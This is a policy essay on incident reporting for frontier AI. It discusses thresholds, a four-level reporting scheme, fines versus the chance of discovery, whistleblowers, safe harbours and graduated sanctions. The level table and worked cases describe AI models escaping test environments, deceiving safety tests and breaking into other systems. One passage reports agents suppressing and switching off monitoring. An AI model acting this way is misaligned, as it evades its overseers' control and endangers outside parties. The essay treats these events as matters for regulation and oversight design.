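Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration, mostly without any legal duty to do so. At least ten other systems supplied data to the main database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%, so some of the coverage came from people other than airlines and pilots.

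The reporting rate for ransomware was far lower. In January 2023 the FBI revealed that it had spent months inside the computers of the ransomware group Hive, where it could see who the victims were. Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, said only about 20% of them had gone to law enforcement.

An AI developer whose model has escaped its controls is in a position closer to a ransomware victim's than to an airline's after a bird strike. A ransomware victim may fear lawsuits and lost customers and can often keep the attack secret, whereas a bird strike leaves a mark on the aircraft and embarrasses nobody. Suppose there are ten hazards a year and a warning about each is worth $50 million. A 91% reporting rate would lose $45 million of that value, and a 20% rate would lose $400 million. These illustrative figures suggest that getting companies to comply can matter more than setting the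 threshold exactly right.

Companies also report too much. After the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and large fines, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. That September, deputy commissioner James Dipple-Johnstone said that in about a third of these calls, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

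The third of calls that fell below the threshold took little effort and saved those companies from filing a formal report. The cost rule also allows for many false alarms. If one useful report in 250 is enough to break even, a scheme in which a third of the reports fall below the threshold may still be collecting too few. An AI authority could offer a similar phone line, so that a developer unsure of an incident's level could get an answer the same day.

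### A proposal for international escalation

The international procedure that Gomez and colleagues designed is useful for a national scheme as well, because its quickest and most urgent checks come first:

1. Assessors check that an AI system played a part in causing the incident and that no legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
2. They escalate immediately if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; if someone has copied out the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the model or shut it down.
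3. They look for related incidents and assess them together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 days for a similar kind of use, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
4. They grade the harm on a five-level scale: negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. Severe or catastrophic harm in any one category leads to escalation.
5. They ask whether the harm is spreading across borders and whether containing it requires action abroad.
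6. They ask whether any of the harm is irreversible and has consequences in other countries.
7. If none of this applies, a near miss that could have been severe, and that could happen to other developers, leads to an alert. Assessors discard the rest.

The treatment of irreversible harm is the most original part. Assessors ask whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and repair the damage to society. For each question, they estimate the share of the change that cannot be undone, from 0 to 1. If someone poisons a model's training data, for instance, the developer can block the source within hours but may have to retrain the whole model to remove the effects.

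Nobody knows these shares early on, so assessors use the worst value that the first evidence allows and revise it later. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep one's options open. An authority can stand down the next day if an incident turns out to be less grave than it assumed, but it may be too late to act if it wrongly dismissed a grave one.

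The harm scale is weaker. Of the ten test cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. The five included the Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm to chatbot users. According to the paper, both passed the severity test once assessors pooled the individual cases, but neither reached "severe" in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both were "substantial" in several categories, and the procedure has no way to combine those ratings. The result therefore seems to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

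The procedure also doesn't use all five levels. At that step, it treats negligible, minor and substantial harm the same way, and it makes no distinction between severe and catastrophic harm. A level is worth having only if it changes what somebody must do. Each extra boundary gives a developer another place to argue that its incident falls just below it.

### A four-level scheme for AI

The following illustrative scheme combines these ideas. It uses lists of events for dangers that have not yet caused harm, as aviation does, and counts for harm that has happened, as European finance does. An incident belongs to the highest level for which it meets at least one criterion.

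| Level | Criteria | First notice due | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, critical | Someone has copied a frontier model's weights, and the developer cannot confirm that they are unusable; the developer cannot confirm that it can shut a model down; a model has given a user expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; ten or more deaths; damage above $100 million | 24 hours | AI incident office, emergency management agency, attorney general |
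| 3, serious | A death or serious injury; damage above $1 million; a model has broken into another organisation's systems | 72 hours | AI incident office, attorney general, any organisation attacked |
| 2, warning | A model has got out of its test environment or deceived its developer's safety tests, without damage | 15 days | AI incident office, which can alert other developers |
| 1, record | A model has got past one control, but another control stopped it inside the developer's own systems | Quarterly table of counts and causes | AI incident office |

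Four further rules make the scheme work:

- The clock starts when the developer has reason to believe that the incident happened and that a model contributed to it.
- The developer starts with the highest level that the first evidence makes plausible. It can lower the level later if it gives written reasons.
- Incidents with the same cause within 90 days count as one, and the developer adds up the harm. A third occurrence raises the level by one.
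- If the danger continues and could injure more people, the level also rises by one.

The first notice at Levels 3 and 4 can be a few lines long. A full account of the causes would follow within a month, as under NIS2. "Serious injury" would have the same meaning as in aviation, which excludes a broken finger.

Sorting incidents into levels saves a great deal of staff time. Suppose five developers have 400 incidents a year between them, of which 340 are at Level 1, 50 at Level 2, nine at Level 3 and one at Level 4. If staff spend 15 minutes on each Level 1 entry, a day on each Level 2 report, ten days on each Level 3 report and 40 days on the Level 4 report, the total is about 190 working days, or roughly one person's year. If they spent ten days on every incident, as they do at Level 3, the office would need 4,000 working days a year, or about 18 people.

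Those numbers depend on developers grading incidents honestly. A developer that calls a Level 3 incident Level 2 gains 12 days and avoids involving the attorney general, so the boundary between those two levels would probably cause the most disputes. The criteria for that boundary are facts an inspector can check afterwards, such as whether an agent logged in to another company's server.

### Three cases

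Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend walking through realistic incidents to find thresholds that are hard to apply under time pressure. The three incidents below are invented for this purpose.

Suppose a developer's security team finds at 9 a.m. on 1 March that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model. Nobody has been hurt. The developer cannot show that the weights are unusable, so the incident is Level 4, and a short notice is due by 9 a.m. on 2 March. On 4 March investigators establish that the files were encrypted and that the thieves never got the key. The developer explains this in writing and lowers the incident to Level 2. The false alarm has cost a few thousand dollars. If the thieves had got the key, the notice would have given the authorities about two days' head start. California's law would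 require no report in either case, and the EU's Code of Practice would allow five days.

**An agent escapes and does no damage.** During a test, an agent finds a way onto the internet, downloads software it needs for its task, and stops when the test ends. This is Level 2 because the agent left its test environment but harmed no one. The developer has 15 days to report it.

The international procedure would make the developer judge how severe the harm could have been, and a company could argue either way about a software download. The four-level scheme classifies an incident only by what the agent did, but this may make a single escape look more trivial than it is. The repetition rule helps: if two more agents use the same route within 90 days, the incident rises to Level 3 and a new notice is due within 72 hours.

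Suppose a criminal tricks a released model into helping with an attack on a clinic's computers, and a patient dies while the computers are down. Police tell the developer six weeks later. One death makes this a Level 3 incident, so the developer must give notice within 72 hours of having reason to believe that its model contributed. It does not have to wait for a coroner to decide whether the patient would have died anyway. If its engineers find that the same trick still works for other users, the incident rises to Level 4 because the danger is continuing.

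California would probably not require a report of this death, because the developer did not lose control of the model and the harm falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The EU's Code gives the developer ten days to report it.

In the four-level scheme, a developer can have longer to report a death than a theft that has hurt nobody, because the deadline depends on what a quick warning can still prevent. Police already know about the death, so a quick report matters less there than for the theft, which only the developer knows about.

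### Changing the levels without a new law

Any figures legislators choose now will probably be wrong within a few years. In California, New York and Illinois, the statutes themselves define a critical safety incident, so only their legislatures can change the definition.

In EU financial regulation, DORA lists the criteria for assessing an incident, such as the number of clients affected, the duration and the losses. The thresholds are in a delegated regulation, which the Commission can amend without new legislation, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. An AI law could likewise list the kinds of event and harm that matter, and let the authority set the figures, deadlines and forms. The statute could still set a minimum, for example by allowing only the legislature to remove an event from Level 4.

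To change a binding rule, a US agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. Khan argues that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable companies, and that open consultation protects against this. But consultation is slow. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and still had no final one in November 2026, and AI developers released several generations of models in that time. Temporary rules could fill the gap. California already lets agencies adopt emergency regulations for 180 days. Such a power would let an authority add a newly discovered kind of incident while it consulted on a permanent change.

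The authority would also need evidence that a level is in the wrong place, and lowering the bar would be easier to justify than raising it. A single grave incident that developers had recorded at Level 1 would show that the criteria were too lax, but it would take many reports to show that a kind of report is useless. If the break-even chance of a real hazard is 0.4%, the authority would need about 750 reports in a row without a real hazard to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. At 50 Level 2 reports a year, that would take 15 years. An office overloaded before then would do better to shorten the form than to stop asking for the reports.

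## When does hiding an incident stop paying?

Hiding an incident can cost a developer less than reporting it. At the fines California and New York have set, a developer that cared only about money would report an incident only if outsiders were almost certain to discover it anyway. Legislators can change this by raising the fine for hiding incidents, making discovery more likely, or reducing the cost of reporting. They will probably need all three, because a fine large enough to work alone would often have to be hundreds of millions of dollars.

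### The developer's choice

Let *K* be what an incident costs the developer once it becomes known, including lawsuits, lost customers and delayed releases. Let *p* be the chance that somebody discovers an incident the developer has hidden, and *F* the extra fine for hiding it. A developer that reports pays *K*. A developer that hides the incident pays *K* + *F* if somebody finds out and nothing otherwise, which averages *p* × (*K* + *F*). Reporting is therefore cheaper when

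*K* < *p* × (*K* + *F*), which is the same as *F* > *K* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *K* is $50 million:

| Chance that somebody discovers a hidden incident | Fine above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 20% | $200 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |

The fine needed rises steeply as discovery becomes less likely. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 20% cuts the fine by $250 million, while raising it from 50% to 60% cuts it by only about $17 million. An authority that finds very few hidden incidents therefore gains the most from finding a few more.

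Nobody knows *p* for AI incidents, but economists have estimated it for corporate fraud. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, so their frauds were more likely to surface than those of other companies. By comparing the two groups, the economists estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. At that rate, the fine in the example would have to exceed $100 million. The chance of detection may well be lower for an incident inside an AI laboratory, which leaves no trace in published accounts.

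The formula can mislead because it treats the developer as a single person. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, and the company paid the hackers $100,000 and kept quiet for a year. After new managers disclosed the breach, Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A jury also convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. A fine on the company may do little to deter a manager who can protect a job or a bonus by hiding an incident and may leave before anyone finds out.

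### What the law charges for silence

SB 53 allows California's Attorney General to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on severity. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the reduction of the maximum from $10 million among the concessions to the bill's opponents. New York's legislature also first passed higher maximum fines, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois act allows that state's Attorney General to sue developers.

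These sums are small for these companies. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes and $200 million, the fine needed when the chance of discovery is 20%, in less than two days.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI's revenue were $10 billion a quarter for a full year, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

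A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026), takes a third approach. It would cap penalties at $1 million per violation but count each day of a continuing violation separately. It would also require developers to report the theft of model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was injured, so they would have far more to report than under the state laws. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

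The last column of this table shows how likely discovery would have to be before reporting paid, if *K* were $50 million and the authority imposed the maximum fine:

| Rule | Maximum fine for failing to report | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 98% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 98%, then 94% |
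| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per day | 20% if discovery comes after 200 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 4% for a company with a turnover of $40 billion |

California's original $10 million penalty would not have changed the result much, because reporting would still have paid only if the chance of discovery exceeded 83%.

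The European maximum looks more than enough, but the Commission must keep its fines proportionate and may never impose it. If developers expected a tenth of the maximum, or $120 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 29% to deter hiding. *K* also tends to be higher for larger companies. If exposure cost OpenAI 1% of a year's revenue, or $400 million, then at a 20% chance of discovery the fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion, which is more than the European maximum.

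Very large fines also make mistakes more costly. Suppose a developer that reports honestly still has a 2% chance of being fined for hiding, perhaps because an official believes the developer noticed the incident earlier than it did. At a 20% chance of discovery, the fine needed to deter hiding rises from $200 million to about $222 million. If the chance of a mistaken fine is 10%, it rises to $400 million. Heavy fines for hiding also give a company a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law requires it to look.

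### A fine that grows by the day

A daily fine punishes a long concealment more than a short one. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding a $50 million incident stops paying once the developer expects discovery to take more than 200 days. The fine is a weaker deterrent for a developer that expects to be discovered within a few weeks.

The daily count also discourages late confession, and the effect grows the longer a developer waits. A developer that has hidden the incident for 100 days would pay up to $150 million if it confessed, the original $50 million plus $100 million in daily fines. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being caught and paying whatever the total has reached by then. The expected cost of silence stays below $150 million until that total passes $750 million, about 600 days later.

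A court could impose much less than the maximum penalty on a developer that confessed, but the developer can't count on this when deciding whether to confess. A published discount for late reports would help, as long as it was smaller than the discount for reporting on time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, shows what a state can do when its reporting law probably does not apply. The Attorney General based the case on two older areas of law. The state argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading its customers and the public about its safeguards. It also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares, because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

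The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reports. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

A court could count violations very differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The total was so large because the courts counted the company's many misleading communications. OpenAI's penalty could also be very large if the court counted each customer who received a misleading statement about safety. Because the outcome is hard to predict, a developer can't rely much on the law when deciding today whether to report an incident.

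The state's other demands may matter more than the penalties. It wants binding orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, and it wants the company to repay money it gained improperly and give up any profits from those practices. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than the penalties would.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. It said earlier that the July break-in did not affect its own customers' data or the availability of its services. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on the allegations.

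The case could make other developers either more or less willing to disclose incidents. Boone reports that the complaint uses OpenAI's own publications as evidence, including its October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A rival could conclude that publishing such findings invites lawsuits. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation, so a rival could equally conclude that withholding details would worsen its legal position.

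Besides the suit, exposure has brought OpenAI a demand for transparency from a coalition of 15 states, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) sees a plausible case for applying the federal anti-hacking statute to break-ins by AI agents, although courts would first have to settle hard questions about intent. Each of these risks raises *K*, and therefore the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile.

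### Who finds hidden incidents

Victims found the Hugging Face intrusion, but an incident may have no victim outside the developer if a model deceives its testers, or if thieves copy its weights and never use them. Such incidents come to light mainly through employees, auditors and investigators.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, industry regulators and the media 13% each, and auditors 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices such fraud, exposed only 7%. No single group found most of the frauds, so a legislator who relied on one of them would miss many.

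A hidden incident is more likely to come out when several people could expose it. Suppose an employee has a 20% chance of exposing it, an auditor 15% and a victim 25%, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75), or 49%, and the fine needed in the $50 million example falls to about $52 million. Without a victim, the chance drops to 32% and the fine needed roughly doubles, to about $106 million. On these assumptions, the heaviest fines should apply to incidents that stay inside the laboratory, because they have no outside victim to expose them.

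#### Employees

Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. This often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. But in 82% of the cases where the study could name the employee, that person reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

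SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee of a developer may tell the authorities that the company has broken the Act, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" it. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no law.

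Large developers must run an internal channel through which members of this narrower group can report anonymously. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates and brief the board on such reports every quarter. The briefings make it harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing.

There are several gaps in the protection:

- Contractors have no protection, though developers often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. Legislators removed them from the bill during drafting.
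- Outside firms that evaluate models are not protected from retaliation either.
- The Act does not define precisely which employees may report a catastrophic danger, so some may have to find out in court.
- A person may use the internal channel in good faith but still have no claim for retaliation if a court finds the belief unreasonable.

The high reporting threshold also weakens the protection. An engineer who told the state about an escape that injured nobody would usually be describing something the developer had no duty to report. The engineer might still be protected if they reasonably believed the company had broken the law, or if they belonged to the narrower group and reasonably feared a catastrophe. But the Institute worries that such a high and uncertain standard will discourage people from coming forward. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would therefore protect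 more employees and produce more reports.

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which OpenAI earns in about eight seconds. SB 53's maximum fine for other violations is $1 million. An employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. This is probably a greater deterrent than the fine, though the employee would have to litigate against a very rich company.

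Rewards might increase reporting, as they seem to have done in health care. But a reward is usually a share of the fine, and 30% of a $1 million fine is only $300,000, possibly less than a senior AI engineer earns in a year. Low fines therefore also weaken the incentive to report incidents.

#### Auditors and investigators

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. The FRONTIER Act would require audits nationally. Large developers would have to give an auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems needed to check whether the developers follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must cover how developers identify critical safety incidents. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but could not make the payment depend on the findings.

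The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. The Department could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. A developer deciding whether to hide an incident would know that outsiders with access to its records were due within months. However, auditors exposed only 10% of the frauds that came to light, which is a reason for caution. They check samples and rely partly on the client to explain them.

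Investigators can demand records that a company would not volunteer. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. In OpenAI's case, the state could ask about a break-in that was already public. Investigators without such a lead must rely on employees, auditors or routine inspections to find one.

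### Charging less for a report

A safe harbour works on the other side of the sum, by making it cheaper to report. Let *R* be what a reported incident costs the developer, which may now be less than *K*. Reporting pays when *R* is less than *p* × (*K* + *F*), or

*F* > *R* / *p* − *K*.

If the state waives $20 million of the $50 million for any developer that reports on time, *R* falls to $30 million. At a 20% chance of discovery, the fine for hiding then needs to exceed 30 / 0.2 − 50, or $100 million, which is half the earlier figure. At a 50% chance, the fine needed falls from $50 million to $10 million. A waiver is particularly effective when hidden incidents are hard to find, because at a 20% chance of discovery each dollar waived reduces the fine needed by five dollars.

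But a waiver can't make up for California's small current fine. With *F* at $1 million and a 20% chance of discovery, the state would have to waive almost $40 million of the $50 million.

An authority may not have that much to waive. It can give up its own penalties, but it can't bring back lost customers or, without a special law, stop victims from suing. If $10 million of the $50 million were penalties, waiving them all would reduce the fine needed only from $200 million to $150 million.

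Confidentiality can reduce *R* further without waiving any penalty. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law, so a developer that reports may avoid the publicity that would follow if a journalist found the incident. In the example, if a confidential report cost the developer less than $10 million in total, reporting would pay even with no extra fine for hiding. But California's Office of Emergency Services could pass the report to the Attorney General, who may sue.

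#### The economic argument

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the general case in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a violation carries a $100 million penalty and the authority catches one violator in five. A company that breaks the rule then pays $20 million on average. If the authority sets a penalty of slightly less than $20 million for companies that confess, they will confess. Breaking the rule still costs them almost $20 million, so the authority loses almost no deterrence, and it no longer has to investigate the companies that confessed.

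Prompt reports of AI incidents may also help the authority limit the damage. But the argument depends on the authority continuing to look for violators who stay silent. If it stopped, *p* would fall, and so would the highest penalty at which companies would be willing to confess.

#### Aviation and environmental law

American aviation shows how a safe harbour can exclude the worst conduct. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The aviation regulator may still record the violation. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify. NASA removes the names from reports, except reports of accidents and crimes, which it passes to the authorities.

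This protects people who make honest mistakes. It would be harder to apply to a company that lowered a model's safeguards for a test and then lost control of the model, because the accidental escape would have resulted from a deliberate decision.

The closest precedent for companies is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy. A company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. The company must also find the violation before the government or somebody else would have.

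Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, so self-reporting seems to have been a reasonable sign of good faith. But companies that volunteer may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, so this does not prove that a safe harbour would improve a reluctant company's conduct.

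In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the formula, since enforcement makes companies expect a higher chance of discovery and immunity reduces the penalty for reporting.

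The weakness was that companies mostly disclosed minor violations, many of which concerned paperwork. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) showed this by comparing the disclosed violations with those that the agency found itself. Under an AI safe harbour, developers could likewise report harmless escapes and hide grave incidents. To prevent this, the discount and the chance of discovery must both be high enough to make disclosure worthwhile even for the incidents that are most damaging to admit.

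Europe only partly protects companies that report incidents, since the Commission may still punish what a report reveals. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring them instead of fining them. This would need no new legislation, but cautious lawyers would discount it because a policy statement is easier to withdraw than a legal right.

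### Does a safe harbour buy forgiveness for recklessness?

Critics can fairly object that a developer might skimp on safety, cause an incident, report it the next day and get a lower penalty. The safe harbour would then reduce the penalty for carelessness as well as for silence.

Whether this happens depends on what the discount replaces. Under a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of discovery, a careless developer that hides a $50 million incident expects to pay about $10 million. With a $100 million fine for hiding and a $20 million waiver for reporting, it expects to pay at least $30 million whether it reports or hides, about three times as much as before. A $200 million fine with no waiver would deter carelessness even more, because the developer would expect to pay the full $50 million. The objection would be strong if legislators could pass such a fine and authorities were willing to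 impose it, but the tenfold cuts in California and New York suggest that legislators would struggle to pass it.

A vague exclusion for reckless conduct can undermine the safe harbour, especially for developers with the most to hide, who would be the least likely to trust it. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that officials will call its conduct reckless and refuse the $20 million reduction. Its expected cost of reporting rises from $30 million to $40 million, and the fine needed to deter hiding rises from $100 million to $150 million.

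Exclusions based on checkable facts would do less damage. The aviation and environmental schemes both refuse relief to recent repeat offenders, and an AI scheme could refuse it to a developer that had already seen the same failure and carried on without fixing it. Victims would keep their right to compensation, and the developer would have to repay any money it saved by neglecting safety.

The events at OpenAI over the summer show how this could work. A company that reported an escape like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May would get the discount if it met the deadline. If it kept running similar tests without closing the gap, and its agents then broke into another company in July, it would have to pay the full fine for the second incident even if it reported it. That would give developers more reason to act on the first warning, but a developer that had ignored it would also have more reason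 to hide the second incident. The fine for hiding a repeated failure would therefore have to be higher than the fine for hiding a first one.

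## Why should sanctions rise in steps, and what would the steps be?

A penalty heavy enough to stop a developer from hiding a disaster would be far too harsh for a report that arrives two days late. An authority that has only that penalty will usually leave it unused, and developers will notice. Graduated sanctions start with a notice and can end with an order to switch a model off, which gives the authority a response it can realistically use for each kind of failure. The evidence that they work is fairly good for farmers and fishers but thinner for large companies. For AI, the authority must also be able to start near the top of the scale when a developer has hidden an incident or a model is an immediate danger.

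### Light first penalties in shared forests and fisheries

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how communities share forests, fisheries and irrigation water without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features of the arrangements that lasted. One was graduated sanctions, meaning that people who broke the rules were likely to face penalties that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other users, or officials answerable to the users, imposed these penalties.

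In the Japanese villages that Ostrom described, guards looked for people who cut grass or timber out of season. A villager who made amends quickly might owe a guard only some cash and sake. Serious or stubborn offenders could face ostracism and, as a last resort, banishment.

Ostrom's explanation was that most people follow a rule as long as they believe others do too. A small penalty shows the offender that somebody is watching, and shows the neighbours that cheats don't get away with it. A family that took too much hay in a bad winter pays a little and goes on cooperating, whereas a ruinous fine might leave it resentful and less willing to obey next time. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, also notes that simply letting people in experiments talk to one another reduced overharvesting.

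The comparison with AI is limited because villagers who strip a forest lose their own firewood, while much of the damage from an AI incident can fall on outsiders. Developers may therefore be less willing than villagers to cooperate after a mild penalty.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) made a similar argument about companies. In their "enforcement pyramid", a regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. They argued that persuasion works because the company knows what the regulator can do next.

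The argument starts from companies' mixed motives. Braithwaite interviewed managers and watched inspections, especially in nursing homes. Some managers spent money on their residents even when they faced almost no legal risk for not doing so. Others cared only about profit, and many behaved differently at different times. An inspector who threatens everybody offends the conscientious managers, while one who only persuades lets the others take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

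They recommend tit-for-tat, a strategy the political scientist John Scholz had applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it as soon as it complies again. A company may gain by cheating once, but it loses the benefits of cooperation in its later dealings with the regulator.

Escalation also helps a regulator tell careless companies from defiant ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 companies that report late are careless and ten are defiant. After a warning, 10% of the careless companies and 80% of the defiant ones report late again, which leaves nine careless companies and eight defiant ones. If the same rates hold after a second warning, about one careless company and six defiant ones offend a third time. Reserving heavy fines for third offences would therefore mean that they fall mostly on defiant companies rather than careless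 ones.

A regulator whose only sanction is drastic deters less than the sanction's severity suggests, because it can rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. Suppose closure would cost a company $1 billion, but the company thinks the chance of closure is one in 1,000. The expected cost is $1 million. A $20 million fine that the regulator would impose half the time has an expected cost of $10 million, so it is the stronger deterrent.

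A penalty that never rises encourages companies to delay compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin, who found that a rational company may hold out even when complying would be worth the cost, because negotiating postpones the expense and may win concessions. Penalties that grow while the company holds out can cancel the benefit of delaying.

The theory may be most useful to a reporting duty for what it implies about information. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who behave like friendly persuaders learn more than those who behave like police. A mine's safety director, for instance, might privately ask an inspector to order a repair that head office had refused to fund. But staff have more reason to talk if they believe the regulator sometimes punishes.

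### What happened when researchers tested the idea

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked Ostrom's eight features against 77 cases drawn from 91 studies. Thirty-six cases had usable information on both graduated sanctions and the outcome. Graduated sanctions were present in 13 of the 17 successes and 7 of the 19 failures. If graduated sanctions and success were unrelated, a gap this large would be unlikely (*p* = 0.019).

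These are field studies, so something else may explain both the sanctions and the success. Having the sanctions on paper was also not enough. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, whose rules all included graduated penalties, but only the successful community applied them strictly.

Monitoring was more strongly linked to success than sanctions were. Monitors who belonged to the community or answered to it were present in 27 of 29 successful cases but only one of nine failures. An AI authority with a limited budget should probably pay for inspectors before it refines its penalties.

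Longer historical records give less support to graduated sanctions. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examines the written rules of 24 Dutch, English and Spanish commons that each lasted at least 180 years. Commoners who governed themselves used fewer sanctions, and they kept graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the resource. De Moor and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated the cost of designing and enforcing sanctions. However, the study covers only long-lived commons, so it cannot show whether graduated sanctions would have saved those that collapsed early.

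A laboratory experiment can test cause and effect more directly. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, had participants share a resource and punish one another. They compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, whose severity depended on the offender's record. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. The experiment only partly supported the idea that people cooperate more under sanctions they have chosen themselves. This is mildly reassuring for AI, because legislators would impose the sanctions on developers, though no laboratory game reproduces the commercial pressure developers face.

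A mild penalty can also backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and stopped feeling that lateness was wrong.

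Sanctions for AI developers should therefore begin with a correction notice, because a rich company could treat a small fine as a fee for silence. Fines should come later, and only when they are large enough to hurt the company.

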